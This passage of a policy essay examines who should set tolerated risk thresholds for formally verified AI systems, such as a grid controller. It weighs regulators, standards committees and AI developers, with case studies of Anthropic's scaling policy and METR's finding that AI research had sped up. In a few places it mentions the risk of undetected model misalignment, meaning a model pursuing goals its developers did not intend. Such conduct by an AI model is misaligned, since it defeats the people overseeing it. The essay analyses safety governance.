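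| Share allowed to the system | 10% | 10% (invented) |
| Limit for all its failures together | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 2.6 million hours |
| Number of catastrophic failures | 100 (assumed) | 40 (invented) |
| Limit for each failure | 1 in 1 billion hours | 1 in 105 million hours |

The inputs to this calculation are much weaker than they were for airliners, so the result is less precise than it looks. The limit for the whole controller is still in a plausible range, 2.6 times stricter than one in a million per hour.

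Britain has a long record of grid disturbances but not of ones caused by AI controllers, so the 10% share cannot come from data. Somebody has to decide how much of the nation's blackout risk a new controller may account for. The existing rate is itself a modelled estimate, because the event is too rare to count. If a regulator had tied ε to NESO's estimate for falls in grid frequency to 49.2 Hz, the limit would have loosened almost fourfold in 2025, when NESO revised one input.

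Listing the failures is a bigger problem. Aircraft engineers can name the functions of a rudder or a fuel pump and work out what happens when each one fails. Engineers can also list some of the grid controller's possible failures, such as holding too little reserve, disconnecting a healthy cable, or draining every battery before the evening peak. But a neural network could also make a bad decision in a combination of circumstances that nobody listed. Suppose the controller can actually cause a collapse in 400 ways, and each one just meets the limit calculated for 40. Together they would cause collapses about as often as everything on the grid does today, nearly doubling the total rate.

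A proof removes one of these difficulties. British aviation officials divided their allowance by 100 because they could not practically check the total probability. A verifier computes an upper limit on that total directly, so a regulator could set the threshold at one in 2.6 million hours without counting the possible failures. But omitting a cause of collapse from the world model is as dangerous as omitting a failure from the list.

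The FAA also offers its probabilities only for "statistically controllable" hazards, such as parts that wear out at a known rate. It accepts that complex systems may be impossible to test exhaustively for design errors, so it relies on disciplined development, with more rigour where an error would be more dangerous. Software does not wear out, so most failures of an AI controller would probably be design errors, and 10⁻⁹ would not be a natural measure of them even in aviation. The rule against single failures might constrain the vendor more. If one bad output from one network could collapse the grid, the vendor would normally need an independent backup, however improbable that output was.

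Finally, AI systems tend to lack a stable design. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, it must at least assess how the change affects the safety analysis. A vendor that retrained its controller every month would have to give the regulator a new assessment every month. A verified system could be easier to reassess than an aircraft, because rerunning a proof in software takes far less work than repeating an engineering analysis. The regulator would then have to check only whether the world model and specification still held.

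For general-purpose AI, the method has almost nothing to start from. Koessler and colleagues describe estimating its risks as extremely hard. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare catastrophes may give only a very broad range, with no clear threshold, unless regulators provide guidance.

### Why give the number to a regulator

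Every derivation above requires a value judgement. The case for having regulators set the tolerated probability is that they have a better claim than anyone else to make that judgement.

HSE argued that people do not bear industrial risks by choice, and that the benefits often go to others. A dam, for example, endangers those who live below it and supplies electricity to people far away. HSE thought society could settle such questions only "by public discussion and through our representative institutions and legal processes". At the time, a statutory commission oversaw HSE. A minister appointed its chairman, and its nine other members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public. The commission could not instruct HSE in a particular licensing case, and ministers answered to Parliament for nuclear safety. An AI developer has no comparable chain of accountability to the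 people its product might harm.

Developers also have reason to accept more risk than outsiders would. Koessler and colleagues make this their first argument for risk thresholds, which limit harm to society rather than to the company. They add that companies have strong incentives to call whatever risk they have estimated acceptable, and that a limit fixed in advance makes this harder. A regulator acting for everyone else would also care about the extra accident risk that barely affected the two players in Dalrymple's model.

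Competition is a more practical reason for a regulator to set the limit. If one vendor of grid controllers holds itself to an ε ten times stricter than its rivals, it may need more reserve power, offer smaller savings and so lose customers. A regulator can impose the same limit on every vendor. Stating the limit in a common unit, such as expected deaths or damage in pounds, also lets the regulator compare different dangers. Koessler and colleagues expect such limits to lead to more consistent spending on safety than separate limits on an AI's abilities in, say, hacking and biology.

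### Where regulators fall short

Regulatory expertise is expensive to keep. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government admitted that specialist regulators' pay had not kept pace with the skill their work requires. Britain let 22 years pass between starting up Sizewell B and starting to build its next nuclear station, and most of the workforce retired, changed industry or went abroad. A regulator of verified AI would need people who could examine a world model of the grid and the specification attached to it, and would have to compete for those people with the companies that build such models and specifications.

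Regulators also revise their numbers slowly. By the time the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance with the current version, Congress had demanded clearer documentation of failures after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but the probabilities still come from the work on Concorde. HSE (2025) was reviewing inspector guidelines it wrote in 2001 and last amended, slightly, in 2003, and it did not intend to change the principles of its framework. In a mature industry this may not matter much, since manufacturers can plan around a stable limit and the service record shows whether it works. A limit for AI would have no service record behind it, so an early mistake could last for decades.

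A derived number can also look more exact than the estimates that engineers compare with it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, gives the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident. After recalculation, it was twice as likely. Watts Bar would have failed a limit set between the two results and later passed it, with no change to the plant itself. The FAA handles such uncertainty by accepting a calculated probability up to three times the catastrophic limit as "on the order of" that limit, and it does not rely on the calculation alone.

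Regulators also have their own incentives. In the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the economist John Fingleton, who led the independent taskforce behind it, wrote that "the system punishes failure but cannot reward success". An official may lose their career for approving a dangerous plant but is rarely blamed for delaying a safe one. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the criticism that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet, requiring ever-lower risk even when the benefit is negligible.

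The dispute that followed shows how much depends on small steps in a derivation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear safety in Britain, has a target of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) for the public's annual radiation dose from a nuclear site. The UK government called this overly conservative, because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources. In its work on tolerability, HSE had equated an annual dose of 1 mSv with a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 20,000. On that conversion, 0.02 mSv is a risk of 1 in a million, the level that the British framework calls broadly acceptable. The government objected to treating that level as something operators should pay to reach, but did not propose to change the scientific model that links dose to cancer.

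Fingleton's taskforce recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. An elected government has a stronger mandate than a regulator, but it may also have an interest in getting the power stations built. In March 2026 ministers announced a panel of independent experts to define how the nuclear sector should apply HSE's terms. They also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, and to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. HSE's framework and the legal dose limits were to stay the same.

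The public was consulted after ministers had told regulators to consider and implement the panel's advice as appropriate, and had promised further action if the result fell short of what they intended. ONR opened an eight-week consultation on its revised assessment principles in July 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), and expected to publish the final version in December. In 1988 HSE had put its reasoning to the public before a second inquiry tested it, and one of its numbers changed as a result. The 2026 consultation was also open to everyone, but respondents had less opportunity to change the outcome.

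### Should the number decide?

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds for advanced AI. They want these thresholds to inform decisions alongside other considerations, but not determine them, because risk estimates are so unreliable. For now, they advise companies to define risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, since an AI's abilities are easier to measure than the harm it will do. Regulators could use risk thresholds more directly as estimates improve.

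British planning policy sets a fixed limit on the population around a proposed nuclear site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation applies a formula that counts people living within 30 kilometres and gives more weight to those who live closer. Without the weighting, the limits are equivalent to 5,000 people per square kilometre in any of twelve slices of the surrounding circle, and 1,000 within any distance from the reactor. A site that exceeds either limit fails. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) criticises the formula, noting that the other factors in national policy are flexible while this one is pass or fail. It concedes that the formula gives developers certainty. A flexible limit gives them less certainty and gives officials more room to yield to pressure.

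Koessler and colleagues also worry that a threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and a mathematical guarantee does not remove that incentive. A vendor that builds its own world model can lower the calculated risk by leaving out a way for the grid to fail. The regulator would have to control the world model, or at least audit it, before a certificate could be strong evidence that the risk is low.

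Raman and colleagues recommend that several kinds of stakeholder deliberate over thresholds, and that the thresholds include a safety margin. They would accept "good, not perfect" thresholds and err towards safety while data are scarce. A tenfold margin would tighten the grid controller's limit from one in 2.6 million hours to one in 26 million. Ofgem could require a certificate at that level for approval and still refuse a controller whose world model had failed to predict recent disturbances. If a controller narrowly missed the limit, Ofgem could ask for more tests or a stronger backup before deciding, much as the FAA weighs engineering judgement alongside a calculated probability.

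## How standards committees set the number or pass it on

After setting a limit, a regulator still needs detailed rules for designing and testing the system. It usually takes many of them from technical standards, in which committees of specialists set requirements for a product or the process of making it. The main international publishers of standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Some committees write risk figures into their standards, while others prescribe how to choose a figure and leave the choice to whoever builds the product.

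### From draft to legal force

In the EU, a standard written by a private body can acquire legal effect. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first requests a standard to support a particular law. For the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as France's AFNOR and Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text in working groups, where experts try to reach consensus.

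The draft then goes to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to a national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national bodies normally hold a formal vote afterwards. If they adopt the standard, the Commission checks it against the law and the original request, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it passes.

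Citation gives a text, called a harmonised standard, a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A vendor may comply another way, but it must then show compliance without the help of the presumption, so most vendors will probably follow the standard.

National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited, and the European Commission can then restrict or withdraw its legal effect. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that it must ensure a standard satisfies the law but may not interfere in the technical content of one that does. If an acceptable failure rate counts as technical content, a private committee can choose it without any public body deciding that it is right.

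### The failure-rate bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, comes closest to supplying a tolerated violation probability. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a tenfold band of dangerous failure rates. The bands below are for systems that operate continuously, such as a grid controller. Systems that rarely act, such as an emergency shutdown, have separate bands in failures per demand.

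| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Grid figures that fall in the band |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | NESO's estimate for falls to 48.8 Hz today (3.8 per million hours) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | The limit from the aviation method (one in 2.6 million hours) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | The same limit with a tenfold margin (one in 26 million hours) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | The limit for each of 40 separate failures (one in 105 million hours) |

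An ε of exactly one in a million per hour falls just outside SIL 2, because each band excludes its upper limit. The bands are also wide, so a vendor could describe a controller as SIL 2 whether its chance of a violation in a year was about 0.09%, at the strict end, or about 0.87%, at the loose end.

To find which level in the table a grid needs, engineers estimate how often harm would occur without the safety system and compare that with the tolerable risk. The gap between the two determines the level. The standard defines tolerable risk in terms of society's current values but gives engineers no procedure for finding out what those values are. Its suggested methods include the British ALARP principle and a decision chart called a risk graph, which users must calibrate themselves. One company's calibration could put a grid collapse at SIL 2 and another's at SIL 4, where the tolerated rate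 of dangerous failures is about a hundred times lower. Both companies would also have to decide whether a blackout counts as a dangerous failure.

The IEC's committee did set some numbers itself. It lets no one claim a rate below one dangerous failure per billion hours for a single continuously operating system, so a vendor with a proof of one per trillion hours would get no extra credit. This limit is a sensible precaution if the world model behind the proof can be wrong. For an ordinary control system not designed as a safety system, the lowest rate anyone may claim is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

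A verified controller would fit IEC 61508 awkwardly even at the right level. Engineers using the standard calculate failure rates mainly for hardware, which breaks at random. For software, the committee lists development techniques for each level. The 2010 edition recommends formal proof at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4, but advises against using AI to correct faults at all three levels. A vendor could therefore present a proof as evidence of careful development, but the probability in its certificate would have no obvious place in the assessment.

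### Standards that leave the number to the developer

An automated car can brake hard for a shadow even when every part of it works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such dangers, which arise from the limits of a function rather than from a fault. Its central requirement is that developers define an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harmful incidents per hour of driving, and then a validation target, such as the number of test hours needed to show that the car meets the criterion.

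Developers can derive the criterion from accident statistics, or from a principle such as being at least as safe as comparable existing systems. The standard contains worked examples but no mandatory figure. Once a developer has chosen the criterion, much of the remaining work is statistical. If the grid controller's criterion were one violation in 2.6 million hours, validating it with 95% confidence would require about 7.9 million hours, or 900 years, without a violation. A proof could replace most of those hours, but the vendor would then need a target for the world model, such as how many real disturbances it must predict correctly.

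ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, explicitly leaves the manufacturer to decide what level of risk is acceptable and specifies no level itself. Senior management must set a policy for making that decision, taking account of regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and known stakeholder concerns. The manufacturer writes the resulting criteria into a plan, estimates each risk, reduces it where necessary and compares what remains with the criteria.

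A manufacturer whose device misses its own criterion may still accept the risk if it cannot practicably reduce it further and shows that the medical benefits outweigh it. A grid vendor working to the same rules could choose its own ε, miss it, and argue that the savings justified the extra blackouts. Medical regulators limit this freedom by reviewing many devices before sale, and the law can override the standard. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 listed points on which the standard fell short of EU law. For instance, EU law did not let manufacturers dismiss a risk as negligible or stop reducing it because of the cost.

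Committees have good reasons to leave the number open. One figure could not suit both a pacemaker and a thermometer, and a committee of engineers has no obvious right to decide how much risk patients should bear. Requiring a manufacturer to write down its criteria also lets a regulator challenge them. But without a regulator, two grid vendors could follow the same standard with values of ε a hundred times apart. Both could truthfully claim conformity, and a buyer who saw only that claim could not tell which controller was safer.

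The AI Act could lead to the same result. It requires the remaining risk in a high-risk AI system to be "acceptable" but sets no general figure. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on a specific outcome, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. This tendency may be countered by the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, under which requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard would have trouble meeting that test if it let every vendor pick its own ε. Fixing ε could make the test easier to meet, but a private committee would then have made the value judgement for everyone.

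### Machine-learning standards in late 2026

JTC 21 has not yet had to resolve this, because most of its standards are unfinished. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. That month, EN 18286 became the first of the standards to gain legal effect. It covers quality management, and it gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. A vendor can now use a harmonised standard to show that it has a proper quality management system, but not that its remaining risk is acceptable. The risk management standard was still in development in October.

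A committee that only writes technical details can still delay the public's legal protection by finishing late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems and gives the late standards as one reason. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, which include safety components in electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts. Until the December 2027 date, a grid vendor in the EU does not have to meet the Act's requirement of acceptable risk.

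CEN and CENELEC also shortened their own procedure. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a delayed AI standard skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version, after publication. The accelerated process also had a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the process could undermine consensus. If one of these standards contained an ε, it could take legal effect before anyone answered the objections raised to it during the enquiry.

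In aviation, a standard for machine learning is also behind its original schedule. Existing aviation practice relies on tracing each written requirement to particular lines of code, which engineers cannot do for behaviour that a neural network learned from data. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, has worked on the problem since 2019, with members from industry, aviation authorities and universities. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, lists a target of June 2027 for two companion documents. One is an analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward and would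 be a natural way to train a grid controller.

ARP6983/ED-324 is a process standard, so its committee does not have to decide how rare a catastrophe should be. Aviation authorities already publish the 10⁻⁹ figure, and manufacturers use the standard to build evidence that they can meet the authorities' requirements. Dividing the work this way would be harder under the AI Act, because no EU authority has published an equivalent figure for the Act's standards committee to use.

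### Who sits on the EU committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, including four current Microsoft employees.

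The group also counted members of national committees, which matter because national delegations hold the votes. More than half of the French committee came from industry, as did 30 of the 52 listed members in the Netherlands. In Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation, over half of the 89 members came from industry and two came from civil society.

JTC 21's own count differs. It comes from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group, led by a trade union representative, sent to members in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. A year before giving that figure, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied the majority, and defended this as useful for highly technical work.

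Neither count is conclusive. Corporate Europe Observatory relied on people's online descriptions of themselves and missed part of a committee that the Commission put at more than 200 experts. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check who answered or how they were classified. Some of the difference may come from consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with companies, while some may appear as independents in the questionnaire. If the 24 consultants are not counted as industry, the industry share in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample falls from 55% to 38%.

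A headcount also reveals little about who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards. Large companies can join the national bodies of every country where they have an office. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European Consumer Organisation, said on the record that experts from different countries but the same company defended each other's comments.

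Smaller interests do have some influence. Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms, leads the working group for the risk and quality management standards. The EU funds it and three other organisations, which represent consumers, workers and the environment, to take part in standardisation, but none of the four has a vote. The trade unions' organisation receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not just those for AI.

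### What committees are qualified to decide

The Commission's strongest argument for industry's role is expertise. People who build control systems know how sensors drift, which faults occur together and what a test can detect. A regulator would struggle to hire people with that knowledge in every field. Committees can also set standards for many countries at once, which would help a vendor selling the same controller to 100 grids. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions of ISO's, and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions of the IEC's.

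International standards can also spread a poor definition from one committee to another. Some participants wanted JTC 21 to base quality management under the AI Act on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. That standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One expert on both committees said that the ISO/IEC definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit. A vendor supplying a power grid, for example, could have weighed the harm of a blackout against its own lost sales. On review, the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, but the dispute had already delayed the work by more than a year.

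ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, and committees can use what engineers have learned from accidents since the last edition. This is an advantage over figures that regulators leave in place for decades, but it is still slow for AI. A European standard takes six years to develop on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting this to four years, mainly through firmer deadlines and wider use of specifications from elsewhere.

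People bound by a standard often have to pay to read it. In 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law, and the October proposal would make them free to read. The Commission argued that this interest does not extend to drafts or minutes, because a standard has no legal effect before it is cited. But by the time a standard is cited, the committee has made its choices. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness while standards are being developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

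Corporate Europe Observatory had also asked for conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission refused because such rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and the committee would lose their expertise. That answer is reasonable when the committee is deciding how to measure a controller's failure rate, since other engineers may be able to find the errors in a biased method, but it is weak when the committee is deciding how high the rate may be. A looser limit benefits the vendor while households suffer the blackouts, and knowing how a controller works gives an engineer no special authority to choose between their interests.

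## When developers set their own thresholds

If neither a standard nor a regulator sets the threshold, the company that builds the system chooses it. A vendor of grid controllers, for example, would decide how often its product may cause a blackout and also produce the evidence that it stays within that limit. Developers of the most capable AI models have worked roughly this way since 2023, though without formal proofs.

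### What a certificate leaves to the developer

The vendor writes the safety specification, builds the world model, sets the risk limit ε and decides which parts of the product the proof covers. Anyone who has the certificate can run a simple program to confirm that the limit holds for that specification in that world model, but the program doesn't check whether the specification or the world model was a sensible choice.

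Suppose a controller would cause a blackout in 1% of years. The vendor could disclose this by setting ε at 1%. It could also advertise an ε of 0.1% by leaving the winter storms that cause most of the failures out of the world model, or by counting only blackouts longer than an hour as violations. Or it could verify the program that schedules the batteries but not the one that installs updates overnight. All of these certificates could be mathematically valid, but only the 1% figure would alert a buyer to the risk. A vendor could also try twenty specifications and publish the one that passed. An outside expert who obtained the files could read the assumptions and check whether the world model includes winter storms.

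### Why a developer would choose a looser limit

A simple model illustrates how far a developer's choice could differ from the public's. Suppose a looser limit saves money because the controller can hold less power in reserve, and each tenfold loosening saves the same amount. The yearly gain is then g·ln(ε/ε₀), where ε is the yearly probability of a violation, ε₀ is a strict limit with no gain, and g measures how much loosening is worth. If g is £1 million, each tenfold loosening brings in £2.3 million a year.

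Against this stands L, the loss that the chooser would bear if a violation happened, multiplied by its probability. The chooser wants to maximise

g·ln(ε/ε₀) − ε·L

Loosening the limit a little more is worthwhile as long as the gain from the next small step, g/ε, exceeds L. The best choice is where the two are equal:

ε = g/L

Suppose a national blackout does £10 billion of damage, and the vendor has £100 million to lose. Any losses beyond that would bankrupt the vendor and fall on others. The vendor would choose an ε of 1% a year, while someone who bore the full £10 billion would choose 0.01%. The vendor's figure is only slightly looser than one in a million per hour.

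The vendor earns £4.6 million a year more under its chosen limit than it would under the stricter one. Expected damage is £99 million a year higher, and other people bear £98 million of that increase.

| Who chooses | g | Loss borne | Chosen ε per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | £1m | £100m | 1% |
| Vendor under heavy competition | £5m | £100m | 5% |
| Vendor liable for a tenth of the damage | £1m | £1bn | 0.1% |
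| Vendor liable for a tenth, under heavy competition | £5m | £1bn | 0.5% |
| Someone who bears all the damage | £1m | £10bn | 0.01% |

Competition raises g, because a vendor that can offer bigger savings also wins contracts from its rivals. The public's preferred limit stays at 0.01%, since moving a contract from one vendor to another doesn't benefit the country.

Liability, by contrast, gives the vendor a reason to set a stricter limit, provided it can pay the damages. Compulsory insurance can supply the money, but it encourages safety only if the premium rises with ε. With a flat premium, the vendor would bear only the losses the policy excluded, and might choose a looser limit than it would without insurance.

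The model leaves out several things. Customers may keep much of the saving. If they keep four-fifths, every £1 million the vendor gains is worth £5 million to the country, and the public's choice rises to 0.05%. Companies also care about their reputations, and some founders and staff care about strangers' safety, so a developer may act as if L were larger than its financial loss. The gain also doesn't follow an exact logarithm. NESO's prices for extra reserve imply a g of about £2.7 million for the first 200 megawatts and about £12 million for the second 200, which cost a similar amount but reduced the risk much less.

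The model also treats ε as the true risk. If a wrong world model adds a 1% yearly chance of a violation, the hundredfold difference between the vendor's limit and the public's shrinks to a twofold difference in total risk. Control of the world model could therefore matter more than control of ε.

### The limits that AI companies have published

Frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, have no mathematical guarantee and therefore no ε in the strict sense. Their developers still accept some probability of harm with every release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could state these thresholds as risk estimates, model capabilities or safeguards. Raman and colleagues note that 27 countries and the EU announced at the same summit that they also intended to define thresholds, which would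 have challenged the industry's self-imposed limits.

Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. When companies set capability thresholds, they seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and to give much less attention to how likely that harm was.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, lets developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to explain the choice. Companies with the most capable models can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers for each major danger, based on what a model can do, and justify why its use of those tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must include a safety margin, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable.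 The code does not set the tiers or the size of the margin, and numerical risk estimates are optional. Under similar rules, a grid vendor could propose and defend an ε of 1% a year, and regulators would have no official figure to compare it with.

Some companies have published numbers that only partly define an acceptable risk. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI would accept a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about making biological weapons. The probability that somebody builds a weapon could be far higher or lower than 1 in 20, because the threshold only limits the share of test questions the model answers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but set no probability for it.

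Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates risk in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to notice. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has revised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low. Readers cannot tell whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times. The February assessment had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on the models. In a verified system, the same oversight would be a gap in the world model, and the certificate would still have passed.

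### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. The frameworks became a basis for regulation in the EU, California and New York, so a threshold that a company sets for itself can influence what lawmakers later require of everyone.

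The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed Anthropic to loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025.

Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of protection, including tests to warn when models were approaching it, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without publishing those tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the discrepancy. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later pointed out that it had defined the fourth level's capability thresholds. Anthropic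 had disclosed the policy change in a marked-up PDF, but not in the main version history on its website.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by the most capable governments, once a commitment, became a recommendation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) explains that if the company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In Dalrymple's race model, too, a player who holds back alone gets the worst payoff.

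Anthropic also took on new obligations at the same time. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering certain internal models as well as public ones, and it committed to a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, mainly because it dropped the pause, but came to prefer it to a commitment that the company would not honour. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders have to rely on trust.

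When a company makes its safety measures depend on what its rivals do, it also begins to measure the risk its model adds to theirs rather than the total risk. Suppose five companies each have a model that would give a terrorist group a 1% chance of building a weapon, and the group needs only one of them. No company can reduce that chance by withdrawing its model alone, so each can truthfully report that it adds nothing to the danger. Koessler and colleagues warned that if companies counted their competitors' expected AI systems in the baseline, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to. Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose the absolute level of risk as well, and to get its board's approval when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

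This argument would be less useful to grid vendors, because a faulty controller on someone else's grid doesn't make their own any safer. They could argue instead that if they lost the contract, the operator would buy something worse. A controller with a 0.5% yearly risk is safer than a rival's with 1%, but its risk is still fifty times what the public would choose in the model.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

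One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

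In August 2026 Anthropic said that it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before, SiliconANGLE reported. Meanwhile METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, was examining the company's internal data. The study lasted about 11 weeks and included interviews with staff, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's estimate, published on 5 November, was that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the change. The uncertainty was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

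A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

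METR's study may have prompted the decision, but Anthropic was already working on its own analysis. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised to report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). With estimates between 1.3 and 3, a rule that required an observed doubling would have made it easy to deny that the threshold had been met. Including the word "expect" in the rule allows an earlier warning, but makes the result depend on the company's own forecast.

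Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. At this level, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, monitor all critical AI development activity and publish risk reports with outside review. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic dropped the pause partly because burdensome consequences gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. Less than nine months after removing the pause, Anthropic declared that it had reached one.

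A verified system could create the same incentive. A vendor that had to withdraw its controller whenever the calculated risk exceeded ε would have a strong reason to avoid revisions like the one that raised NESO's calculated risk in 2025.

### The case for the developer

Developers have information that nobody else has. The speed-up at Anthropic was much easier to see once METR could include unreleased models in its data. A grid vendor would know which situations its controller handled badly in training and which parts of the world model its engineers had guessed.

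Developers can also act quickly. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risk. He preferred to treat company frameworks like early versions of a product, which developers test and improve. He thought critics should worry less about thin justifications and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they list as open. Karnofsky later led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, so he now has a stake in the approach. By his test Anthropic has done well, with nine versions in less than three years, about half the average time it takes to develop one European standard. But being able to revise quickly also makes it easy for a company to weaken its limits.

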